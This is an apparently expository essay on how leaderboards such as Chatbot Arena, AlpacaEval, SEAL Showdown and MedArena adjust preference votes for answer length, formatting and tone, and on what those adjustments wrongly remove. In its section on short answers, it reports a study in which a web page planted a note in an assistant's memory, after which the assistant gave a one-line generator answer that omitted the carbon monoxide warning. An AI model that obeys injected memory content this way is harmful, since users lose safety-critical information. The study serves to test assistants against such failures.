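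In the main comparison of Huang and colleagues' first round, adjusting for style removed the lead of NVIDIA's model over the best agent-trained model, which had the same base model. NVIDIA's model scored 1,182 points to the other's 1,161 before the adjustment, and 1,094 to 1,095 after it.

### Adding tone and emoji

In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's style control to emoji and tone. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each model's replies into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the user's messages. They then fitted the regression once with all the style features and once with only tone and emoji:

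| Feature | All style features | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Responses with a positive tone won more often, and emoji made almost no difference when tone was the same. Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

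The win rates between tones are less regular than the coefficients. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but very negative answers also beat negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the last result comes from users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. A harsh reply to such a request follows the user's instructions, so its tone is part of its substance. A classifier that ignores the request can't distinguish that reply from unprovoked rudeness, so the regression adjusts for both in the same way.

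### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

On AlpacaEval, every model faces the same baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's preference for the answer of model *m* over that of baseline *b* from three terms, one each for the models, the length of their answers and the instruction *x*:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\beta_m - \beta_b + \varphi_m \tanh\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x\right)$$

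In the length term, *L* is the length of an answer and *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1, or at −1 for negative values. It equals 0.76 for an answer that is longer by one standard deviation, 0.96 for two, and 0.999 for four. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected each further increase in the length difference to matter less.

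The third term accounts for differences in how hard the instructions are for the baseline, which may, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. Instruction difficulty, *d*, can't be a confounder here because every model gets the same instructions. The term is there to explain some of the variation in the verdicts, which makes the other estimates more precise.

The procedure has three steps:

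1. Fit one regression to the results of all models, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1, and keep the estimates of instruction difficulty.
2. Using those difficulties, fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model. A new entry on the leaderboard then leaves older scores unchanged.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the win probability for each instruction, and average the predictions.

Suppose a model writes an answer one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. Its model term is −0.2, its length coefficient φ is 0.8, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × −0.76 = −0.61, so the regression predicts a win probability of 31%. Setting the length term to zero raises the prediction to 45%.

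The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline gets 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 45% into 55%. But the formula uses only the difference in length, so the prediction is the same whether both answers have 50 words or 500. Arena's style control has the same limitation. In the earlier example of two models that write at different lengths, A led B by 0.4 when both wrote short answers and by 0.7 when both wrote long ones. Either regression would return a single number for both cases.

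Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable mediator" because their causal diagram has two paths from the model to the judge's preference. The direct path represents the quality of the answer, and the indirect path runs through its length. Whether the indirect path is undesirable depends on what the score should reward, which can't be determined from the judge's verdicts.

Elsewhere in the paper, Dubois and colleagues call length a "confounder," meaning a feature that predicts preferences at first but may predict them less well once developers optimize for it. Such a feature is an unreliable predictor but need not be a common cause.

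### Verbose and truncated answers

Dubois and colleagues ran their test of concise and verbose instructions on six models to find out how easily a developer could raise a score by changing length. The concise version asked for brevity but still required all the necessary information. These are the win rates for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Standard: raw | Standard: corrected | Verbose: raw | Verbose: corrected |
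|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

The correction cut the range for GPT-4 Turbo from 41.4 percentage points to 9.7, and for Mixtral from 10.9 to 0.7. The range for Claude 2.1 narrowed only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo widened slightly. Dubois and colleagues measure sensitivity by the spread relative to the average score, which fell from 25% to 10% overall. It fell partly because the correction roughly doubled the average scores of some weaker models.

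They also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Over 38 models, correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so the corrected scores agreed better with human votes that were themselves uncorrected for length. This is plausible because model developers could apparently exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people. AlpacaEval's developers had at first left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference, but they changed their minds when the leaderboard's results suggested that such exploitation was possible.

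Developers could also game the correction. A developer could cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leave only those that are about as long as the baseline's and much better. All the bad answers would then be short, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected win rate was 25.9%.

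To defend against this, they add a weak penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ (regularization). The regression then attributes as much as it can to the model term and only the remainder to length. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score, and barely changed the scores of ordinary models.

Two simpler corrections did worse on most counts. One averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. Its correlation with Arena was 0.95, and truncation could raise a score by 40.8 percentage points, because a few good answers could make up one of the two groups. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Its correlation was 0.96, and truncation could raise a score by only 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression.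 Dubois and colleagues still preferred the regression because it estimates the direct effect and its result can be read as a win rate.

### Scale AI's SEAL Showdown

Scale AI collects its votes inside an ordinary chat application, where a user occasionally sees two answers, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model. Even before the style adjustment, the regression therefore includes a term for which model the user was already talking to. The style features are the raw differences between the two answers in tokens, Markdown elements (the marks that produce headers, bold text and lists) and loading time.

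The ranks from September 2025 show how differently the three features act:

| Model | Unadjusted | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

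Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thinking, but acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. Adjusting for loading time is questionable because it can also remove some of the benefit of reasoning. In Scale AI's data, Claude models that reasoned at length before answering did better on harder questions, and that reasoning takes time.

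The case for adjusting for Markdown is stronger. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers when Scale AI queried them through the API, and Scale AI displayed the output unaltered. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth place to fifth. A company that can add its own formatting instructions would want to know how o3 compares with other models when formatting is equal.

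### MedArena

*MedArena* applied Arena's method to 1,571 votes from clinicians. It used relative differences in characters, headers, lists and bold text, and added the presence of citations. The coefficients look quite unlike Arena's:

| Feature | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.631 | 0.297 to 1.008 |
| Lists | −0.399 | −0.751 to −0.053 |
| Length | 0.118 | −0.073 to 0.322 |
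| Citations | 0.113 | −0.096 to 0.316 |
| Headers | 0.085 | −0.057 to 0.219 |

Clinicians may like bold text and dislike lists, but the coefficients could also have opposite signs because the two overlap. If most answers with lists also contain bold text, the regression has to separate their effects using the few answers that have one without the other, which makes the estimates unstable. The list variable also counts only bulleted items, so it misses numbered lists, such as those of treatment steps.

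In *MedArena*, the preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. The coefficient for length was not statistically significant, but its interval reaches 0.322 and includes 0.249, the coefficient that made length the dominant style feature in Arena. A study of this size therefore can't rule out an effect as large as Arena's. *MedArena* concludes from the nonsignificant result that length does not meaningfully contribute to perceived quality once other factors are held constant, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support.

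*MedArena* reports a correlation of 0.96 between adjusted and unadjusted ratings and presents this as evidence that style hardly affects the ranking. However, the adjustment changed the top of its table of ten models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking led GPT-4o by 1,139 to 1,119 before the adjustment and trailed by 1,093 to 1,110 after it. Among the models with reasonably precise ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted the most, gaining 50 points but remaining near the bottom. The paper's text describes a different change at the top, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model missing from the table, moved into first place. All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty intervals, which extend roughly 35 to 50 points on either side of the leading models' ratings.

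### Choosing features and their scale

The features an analyst includes in the regression determine what "equal style" means. The effect of any omitted feature, such as tone in Arena's original version, stays in the model's rating. Including more features removes more of style's effect, but style features tend to occur together, so each addition makes the individual coefficients harder to interpret. In the French data of *What Wins a Vote?*, the estimates for headers and lists each fell by about 60% when the regression included the other formatting features. This overlap is tolerable if the analyst only wants adjusted ratings, which depend on the combined style term, but not if the analyst wants to tell a developer whether to use fewer lists, which depends on the coefficient for lists.

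Analysts sometimes add a feature to the regression to study its influence rather than to remove it. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for AI agents that analyze data, corrects for an answer's position on the screen, but it also includes features of the agents' code execution and reports to find out which ones users favor. Including those features also changes the models' ratings. If a clear report is part of what makes an agent good, the ranking should come from a separate regression that omits the execution and report features.

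Whether to include length is the most consequential choice, and it depends on the estimand. Length had the largest coefficient on Arena, and the AlpacaEval experiment shows how much a one-line instruction can change an uncorrected score. Omitting length still removes part of its influence from the scores, because formatting features absorb that part, as the coefficient for lists did on Arena. The argument for omitting it is that a longer answer may be more complete, which is why *What Wins a Vote?* fits a regression with formatting alone before adding length.

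The analyst also has to decide how to measure a difference. The table compares the three methods on four pairs of answers, assuming a standard deviation of 500 tokens for the tanh version:

| Lengths in tokens | Raw difference | Relative difference | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 500 and 300 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2,200 and 2,000 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| 4,000 and 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

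Using a raw difference assumes that 200 extra tokens matter as much in a long answer as in a short one, and it lets a few very long answers dominate the fit. The tanh version limits the influence of those answers but otherwise makes the same assumption. A relative difference is the same for every doubling, which suits length better if readers notice proportions. It works poorly for features that many answers lack, because one bold phrase against none and thirty against none both give the maximum relative difference of 1, while raw counts distinguish the two cases.

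Coefficients on different scales are not comparable. Scale AI's coefficient for length refers to a difference in tokens, while Arena's refers to a proportion. To find out whether two groups of voters care equally about length, an analyst has to refit both datasets with the same definition of length.

### Model terms and differences between tasks

A regression needs terms for the models even if the analyst cares only about style. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner, but the interval for the length coefficient included zero. Much of longer answers' raw advantage came from models that were both wordier and better liked, and from answers that also had more formatting. Without model terms, the length coefficient would also have reflected the strengths of the models that wrote more.

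Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval gives each model its own. A shared coefficient is estimated from every vote and is hard for any single developer to manipulate, but it assumes that extra length wins votes at the same rate whether a model adds useful detail or repeats itself. Separate coefficients avoid that assumption, but each is estimated from less data, and they make the truncation trick possible.

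Terms for the circumstances of the vote are easier to justify than terms for style, because those circumstances are not part of the answer. In May 2026, Arena began to count battles that interrupt an ongoing conversation. It found that a model had an advantage if its company had also made the model that wrote the earlier replies, so it added a term for this to the regression, alongside one for position on the screen.

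The effect of style can also depend on the task. Suppose a typical difference in length adds 0.4 to the longer response's log-odds of winning on requests for an explanation and nothing on factual lookups, and half the questions are of each kind. A shared coefficient would be about 0.2, so style control would remove only half of wordy models' length advantage on explanations and would penalize them on lookups, where they had no such advantage. An interaction term avoids both errors by letting the coefficient for length differ by task.

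*Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web before answering, estimates the length coefficient separately for each type of user intent, and LMArena has published a similar breakdown by category of question. These separate estimates are less precise because each uses only a fraction of the votes. *MedArena* had about 1,600 votes, so dividing them among six types of question would leave fewer than 300 per type on average. Interactions between style features seem less urgent to model, because *What Wins a Vote?* tested all ten pairs of its formatting features and none remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

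### Calculating the uncertainty

Most of these studies use the bootstrap to compute intervals for the ratings. The analyst draws battles at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original dataset, then refits the whole regression and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting ratings form the interval. Refitting the style coefficients each time matters, because an error in γ carries over to every adjusted rating. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples. *MedArena* drew 100, so the two or three most extreme samples at each end determine its interval.

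In July 2025, Arena replaced the bootstrap with a formula based on the central limit theorem, after checking that the two gave nearly the same intervals. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source software behind its leaderboards, uses this formula and runs more than 30 times faster than the previous code. At the same time, Arena began giving more weight to battles between models that rarely meet, so that models with few votes count fairly. The new weights widened the intervals and produced more ties.

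Resampling battles treats every vote as independent, as *What Wins a Vote?* acknowledges, but one person may cast many votes with the same taste for long answers, which makes the intervals too narrow. This is a small problem for Scale AI, where users with fewer than 20 battles supplied 95.3% of the total. It could be larger for *MedArena*, whose 357 clinicians included a few very active ones. Resampling people instead of battles would account for repeat voters, if the site records who voted.

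These intervals don't account for the analyst's choices about which style features to include. In Li and colleagues' data, Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th when the regression included only length, 8th with only formatting, and 10th with both. More votes would make each rank more precise but wouldn't bring the three ranks closer together.

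## What the adjustment removes when longer answers say more

As in the bleach example, adjusting for length can remove credit from answers that are longer because they are more helpful. How much credit it removes depends on what the extra words usually contain.

### Content and padding

Suppose every answer consists of useful content and padding, both measured in units of 50 words. A unit of content adds 1.0 to the preference score and a unit of padding adds 0.2. The analyst knows each answer's score and total length, but not how much of the answer is padding.

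Suppose also that content and padding vary equally and independently among the answers of any one model. When an answer is one unit longer than usual for its model, the extra unit is on average half content and half padding, so it raises the score by 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is the length coefficient that the regression finds. In general, the coefficient is an average of the two values, weighted by the variance of each part:

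$$\text{length coefficient} = \frac{1.0 \times \text{Var(content)} + 0.2 \times \text{Var(padding)}}{\text{Var(content)} + \text{Var(padding)}}$$

For example, suppose two new models write longer answers than a rival. The first gives the rival's answers plus one unit of content, so its raw lead is 1.0. Style control subtracts 0.6 for the extra length, leaving a lead of 0.4. The second adds one unit of padding instead, and the same subtraction turns its raw lead of 0.2 into a deficit of 0.4.

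Both deductions are too large. Padding adds only length, so the extra length is worth only 0.2, and the substance in a unit of content is worth the other 0.8. An ideal correction for length would leave the first model 0.8 ahead of the rival and the second tied with it. The regression subtracts 0.4 too much from each because its length coefficient includes some of the value of the content that usually comes with length.

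The error grows as content accounts for more of the variation in length:

| Variance within models | Length coefficient | Lead after adding content (raw 1.0) | Lead after adding padding (raw 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only padding varies | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Padding varies three times as much | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Both vary equally | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Content varies three times as much | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
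| Only content varies | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Style control therefore removes the most credit for content when length best predicts content. If content has three times the variance of padding, a model that adds one unit of content keeps only a fifth of its lead. A model that adds one unit each of content and padding has a raw lead of 1.2 but falls 0.4 behind the rival after the adjustment, although its answers contain more content.

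The adjustment also reduces the penalty for leaving out content. With a coefficient of 0.6, dropping a unit of content lowers a model's raw score by 1.0 but its adjusted score by only 0.4. A developer who trains for the adjusted score has less reason to keep a warning that takes 50 words to explain.

These figures don't carry over to Arena and AlpacaEval, because both use logistic regressions and measure length differently, but the same problem arises whenever the regression includes length and omits content. Adding a term for each model doesn't solve it. *What Wins a Vote?* points out that such terms remove stable differences between models but don't isolate causal effects within a model.

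In some datasets, length and quality are hard to separate. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares methods for assessing quality, used pairs of answers designed to differ in quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The researchers then asked returning annotators to judge pairs again with the length difference reversed. They concluded that even this test could not distinguish a bias toward length from a preference for quality, because the longer answers might contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to a target length might change its quality.

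### Desirability and information mass

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to split quality into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts an answer, and it depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy, a statistic that grows as an answer contains more varied material. They assume that quality is proportional to the sum of the two.

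To test desirability, they had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's questions under different instructions and tried to keep information mass constant. With GPT-4 as the judge, biased, illogical, inconsistent and toxic answers all lost to GPT-4's ordinary answers. Ordinary answers pasted three times also lost, so the crudest kind of padding lowered the score. Instructions to be logical or relevant raised the win rate.

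To test the effect of information mass, the amount of information in an answer, Hu and colleagues asked for concise or detailed answers with no other restrictions. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%. They conclude that length affects win rates mainly because longer answers contain more information.

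The experiments show that a judge responds to more than length, but they don't establish the formula. A judge's probability of accepting an answer is already close to a preference score, so measuring desirability this way is partly circular. Entropy also doesn't measure usefulness, since answers full of broad, unrelated details had about the same information mass as ordinary answers and still lost.

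Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the same questions in five ranges of length, and compared each set with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Words requested | Average length | Information mass | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
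| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Each increase in length added less information than the one before, and the last increase lowered the raw win rate. So the value of an extra 200 words depends on how long the answer already is, and a regression on raw length differences does not account for this.

As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which replaces AlpacaEval's fixed baseline answers with answers of matching length. If the model under test writes 500 words, the judge compares them with a GPT-4 answer of 400–600 words. The researchers also asked 25 people who work in technology to judge the answers. These are the win rates of GPT-4 under three prompts, in percent:

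| Prompt | People, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | People, matched baseline | GPT-4 judge, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues criticize length-controlled AlpacaEval because its result for concise answers is 24 points above the human win rate. But the human raters compared answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled score estimates what would happen at equal length. Human votes on answers matched for length are a fairer standard. Against those, the gap is 5.6 points for concise answers, 1.9 for detailed ones and 9.5 for the combined prompt, which was meant to improve both content and length. The largest gap is an underestimate, as one would expect if the regression removes credit for content. Some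 of the gap may also arise because the two methods equalize answers at different lengths.

Matching lengths avoids the need for a length coefficient, but it also removes credit for content, because a longer baseline answer usually says more. In the content-and-padding example, lengthening the rival's answer by one unit of the usual mixture would raise its score by 0.6, and the model that added a unit of content would again lead by only 0.4. Concise answers likewise do better against a matched baseline because a baseline that short also leaves things out. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an answer can change length without changing quality.

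Matched baselines can still show how much of an improvement depends on length. Hu and colleagues compared versions of TÜLU 2, an open language model, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the largest version, DPO lengthened the average answer from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose from 7.3% to 15.7% against the ordinary baseline and from 10.9% to 17.9% against the length-matched baseline. Across the three sizes tested, 53% to 67% of the gain in log-odds remained at matched length. The rest may have come from padding or useful additions.

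### What short answers leave out

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured what assistants leave out when they shorten their answers. The test covers 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. For each decision, a list specifies two or three critical items, meaning information that protects the user or could change the decision. The assistant's memory contains a few facts about the user and, in some runs, a note that the user prefers short, simple answers.

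With this note, all five models tested left out critical items more often. The share of answers missing at least one critical item rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

Cahyono then estimated how much of the loss was associated with shorter answers. Across the models, notes describing the user as anxious, as preferring brevity, or as both made answers 14 percentage points more likely to miss a critical item. Among answers of the same length, the difference was only 3 points. An analyst who compared only answers of equal length would therefore have overlooked almost four fifths of the loss. Holding length constant shows whether the models selected the wrong content for the length they used, but not whether their answers were too short.

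One user with a gasoline generator and an attached garage asked where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. With only the facts in memory, Gemini wrote 333 words that opened with a warning never to run it indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide. With the note about brevity, it wrote 23 words but still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage and windows. After a web page planted a stronger note in its memory that also ruled out warnings, it answered only, "Under an eave or awning."

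A short answer can keep the most important advice, as the 23-word answer does. When Gemini's median answer shrank from 478 to 84 words, the share of critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%, while the share of optional items fell from 45% to 23%. Claude Haiku 5.5 roughly halved the length of its answers and still included 94% of the critical items, down from 98%. Much of what the models cut was therefore less important than what they kept. Modest cuts may do the user little harm, but cutting an answer to a few words can remove an important warning.

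Cahyono did not show that these omissions harm people. Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and no experts in the relevant fields reviewed them. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, its plans were harmful or uninformed about as often after shortened answers as after ordinary ones. But the model could fill gaps from its own knowledge, which a person who has never used a generator may be unable to do.

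Lambert takes the objection to style control further, arguing that "style is intertwined with what the information is" and that a livelier personality benefits users even if it only makes a model more fun. A retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller because of how the author tells it. On this view, the 0.2 that voters give to padding in the example could itself be a benefit, and the ideal deduction would be zero.

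Lambert gives the example of Llama 3, attributing its high Arena scores to answers that were more succinct and clever than those of other models of the time. This is an interpretation of the scores, not an experimental result. Still, a style can win votes by being brief, and adjusting for length alone would leave the benefit of cleverness in the rating.

### Longer answers that are not better

Voters can also reward length or apparent completeness when an answer is no better on the points that matter most. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 votes by clinicians on the medical answers of 13 models. The preferred answers were systematically longer. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the clinicians had also rated both answers in enough detail to compare them on safety:

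| Criterion | Preferred answer rated worse | Preferred answer rated no better |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 45.3% |

In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of the available safety criteria. Something else must have decided those votes, possibly presentation. But these comparisons include ties, and a clinician can reasonably choose the clearer of two equally safe answers. Clinicians seldom preferred an answer they had rated less safe.

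Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of 0.588 against 0.551. They call the first group surface features, but completeness is part of an answer's substance, and clarity affects whether a patient or doctor can use it. All the features together reached 0.731, far less than the sum of the two groups, so the groups overlap heavily. The comparison can't show how much length would matter among equally complete answers.

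Longer answers also failed more often in this study, the opposite of what one would expect if extra length reliably meant better medical advice. Clinicians gave failing ratings for accuracy to 49.6% of long answers and 24.1% of short ones, and the gap for harmlessness was similar. But the difference may come from the questions, since longer case descriptions also had higher failure rates and the models did not all face the same tasks. Some models had to interpret images of heart tracings and did very badly.

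LLM judges can make a more serious error by rewarding additional information that is false. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, a user asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the image doesn't show the name, and the other gives a name and claims it appears on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the name was not visible.

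Zou and colleagues call this preference informativeness bias. They define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. The difference, 59 percentage points, is the measure of bias.

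Zou and colleagues restricted one of their two benchmarks to pairs of nearly equal length, and GPT-4o's bias fell only to 44.6 points. After such matching, the bias across four judges and two benchmarks ranged from 26 to 45.5 points. Zou and colleagues therefore argue that Hu and colleagues' remedy is not enough. GPT-4o also labeled which answers were more informative, so its labels may reflect the same preferences as its judgments, but other judges showed a substantial bias too.

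Longer answers can also add false information, which the content-and-padding example leaves out. If a judge can't distinguish an invented fact from a useful one, it adds 1.0 to the score for either. An adjustment for length then subtracts 0.6 in both cases, so the invented fact still gets as much credit as a real warning.

### Measuring substance and holding it fixed

The adjustment deducts too much because the regression omits content, so one option is to measure content and include it. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for accuracy with about 115,000 votes from Arena. An LLM judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Their regression included this score, thirteen features of the response (such as length, lists and tone), a term for each model, and differences in taste between users.

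Accuracy had the largest effect, mostly at the bottom of the scale. If two answers came from the same model and were otherwise alike in their measured features, an average user would choose one scoring 7 for accuracy over one scoring 3 in 73% of votes, but one scoring 10 over one scoring 7 in only 57%. With accuracy held fixed, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 60% of votes. In this statistical model, that much extra length roughly makes up for an accuracy score of 6 instead of 10.

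The preference for length is therefore not just a preference for accuracy, but it could still be a preference for completeness, because an accurate answer can leave out something the user needs. "Under an eave or awning" contains no false statement, and 40% of the answers in this dataset received the top score for accuracy. To estimate the preference for length without additional content, an analyst would also need to measure how much of the necessary information each answer contains.

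Errors in the measure of content also bias the length coefficient. In the content-and-padding example with equal variances, adjusting for a perfect measure of content would lower the coefficient from 0.6 to the correct 0.2. If half the variance of the measure is random error, the coefficient falls only to 0.47, because length still helps predict the content that the measure misses. Fradkin and colleagues had a second LLM judge rescore a sample of answers. The two judges agreed on an estimated 81% of answers when the scores were grouped as low, middle or high, but they often disagreed about those in the middle group.

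When the regression includes substance, the model terms exclude the votes that each model won through more accurate or complete answers. When Fradkin and colleagues added response characteristics to a simpler regression, the association between a model's benchmark scores and its estimated appeal to users fell by about half. They suggest that part of more capable models' advantage comes from more accurate and better-formatted answers. To discount only style, the analyst has to subtract the style terms and keep the credit for substance in each model's rating. In the example, the model that added content then has its proper lead of 0.8, and the model that added padding is level with the rival.

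The right deduction for length also depends on the user and the question. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 9% of users prefer shorter answers. On some types of prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 66% of votes instead of 60%. So even with a perfect measure of substance, the average preference for length would describe some users and questions poorly.

Researchers can also use measures of substance to correct individual votes. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's vote whenever that clinician had rated the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. This changed the ranking without deducting for length, so a long answer lost credit only if the clinician had rated it less harmless or less accurate.

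Zou and colleagues instead changed how the judge evaluated answers. Their method, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into one reference, and compare the original answers with it. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and bias toward longer answers fell from 32.9 to 20.3 percentage points, although the method made no adjustment for length. At least part of the apparent preference for longer answers came from the judge's failure to check the content.

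### Accepting a different question

A second reply is to keep the adjustment and accept that it changes what the analysis measures. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models predict which texts people reward, such as stories that readers upvote and papers that win prizes, and how much of these preferences a written list of criteria could capture. They controlled for features they considered spurious because a model trained directly on the texts might beat such a list just by exploiting a shortcut such as length.

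Spangher and colleagues controlled for spurious features in three ways. If a feature was common, they fitted models separately at each level of it, for example among texts of similar length. If it was easy to remove, such as a signature, they deleted it from the texts. Otherwise they subtracted the part of each model's prediction that the spurious features could explain. They state that such controls change what is being measured. A model that controls for length, topic or genre predicts which text people choose when those attributes are the same.

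In one collection of Reddit stories, the popular ones were originally 30% longer than the others. Balancing the two groups almost eliminated the difference. The balanced data can show what distinguishes a popular story from an unpopular one of similar length, but not whether readers were right to prefer longer stories, some of which may have had better-developed plots.

The change of target matters much less for another dataset. Spangher and colleagues compared headlines from the BBC's list of most-read articles with headlines from its home page. In the earliest data, the most-read page showed full headlines of about 50 characters, while the home page cut them to about 35. Headline length was strongly correlated with popularity only because of this difference in layout, so controlling for length removed an artifact, not a quality that readers had rewarded.

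Long answers from AI models resemble the stories more than the headlines, because the writer chose the length along with the content. A leaderboard that accepts this second reply should therefore present its adjusted ratings as a comparison at equal length, not as the models' quality with a bias removed. The adjusted lead of 0.4 in the example is then correct as a narrower measure of how far the model would lead if its rival also wrote one more unit with the usual mixture of content and padding.

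## Testing whether the adjusted ranking is better

Votes can support the claim that an adjusted ranking compares models at equal style. Leaderboard publishers often imply the stronger claim that the adjusted ranking is closer to the models' real quality. To test the stronger claim, an analyst has to find out whether the adjustment removed only the votes models gained from style that didn't improve the answer, or also votes they gained from style that did.

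A change in the ranking doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is better. Models change position whenever an analyst adds a feature that predicts votes and differs between models, and both bold text and accuracy meet those conditions. If an analyst added accuracy to the regression, accurate models would fall, and nobody would consider the new ranking better. In the content-and-padding example, style control deducted 0.6 from both the model that added content and the model that added padding.

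*JudgmentBench* describes three ways to test a measure of quality when there is no definitive answer key. Researchers can check whether different judges agree, compare the measure with an outside indicator of quality, or produce answers of known quality and check whether the measure ranks them correctly. Agreement between judges is weak evidence about style, because voters who all like bold text will agree. The main evidence therefore comes from outside indicators and from experiments that change the answers.

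### The Compar:IA study

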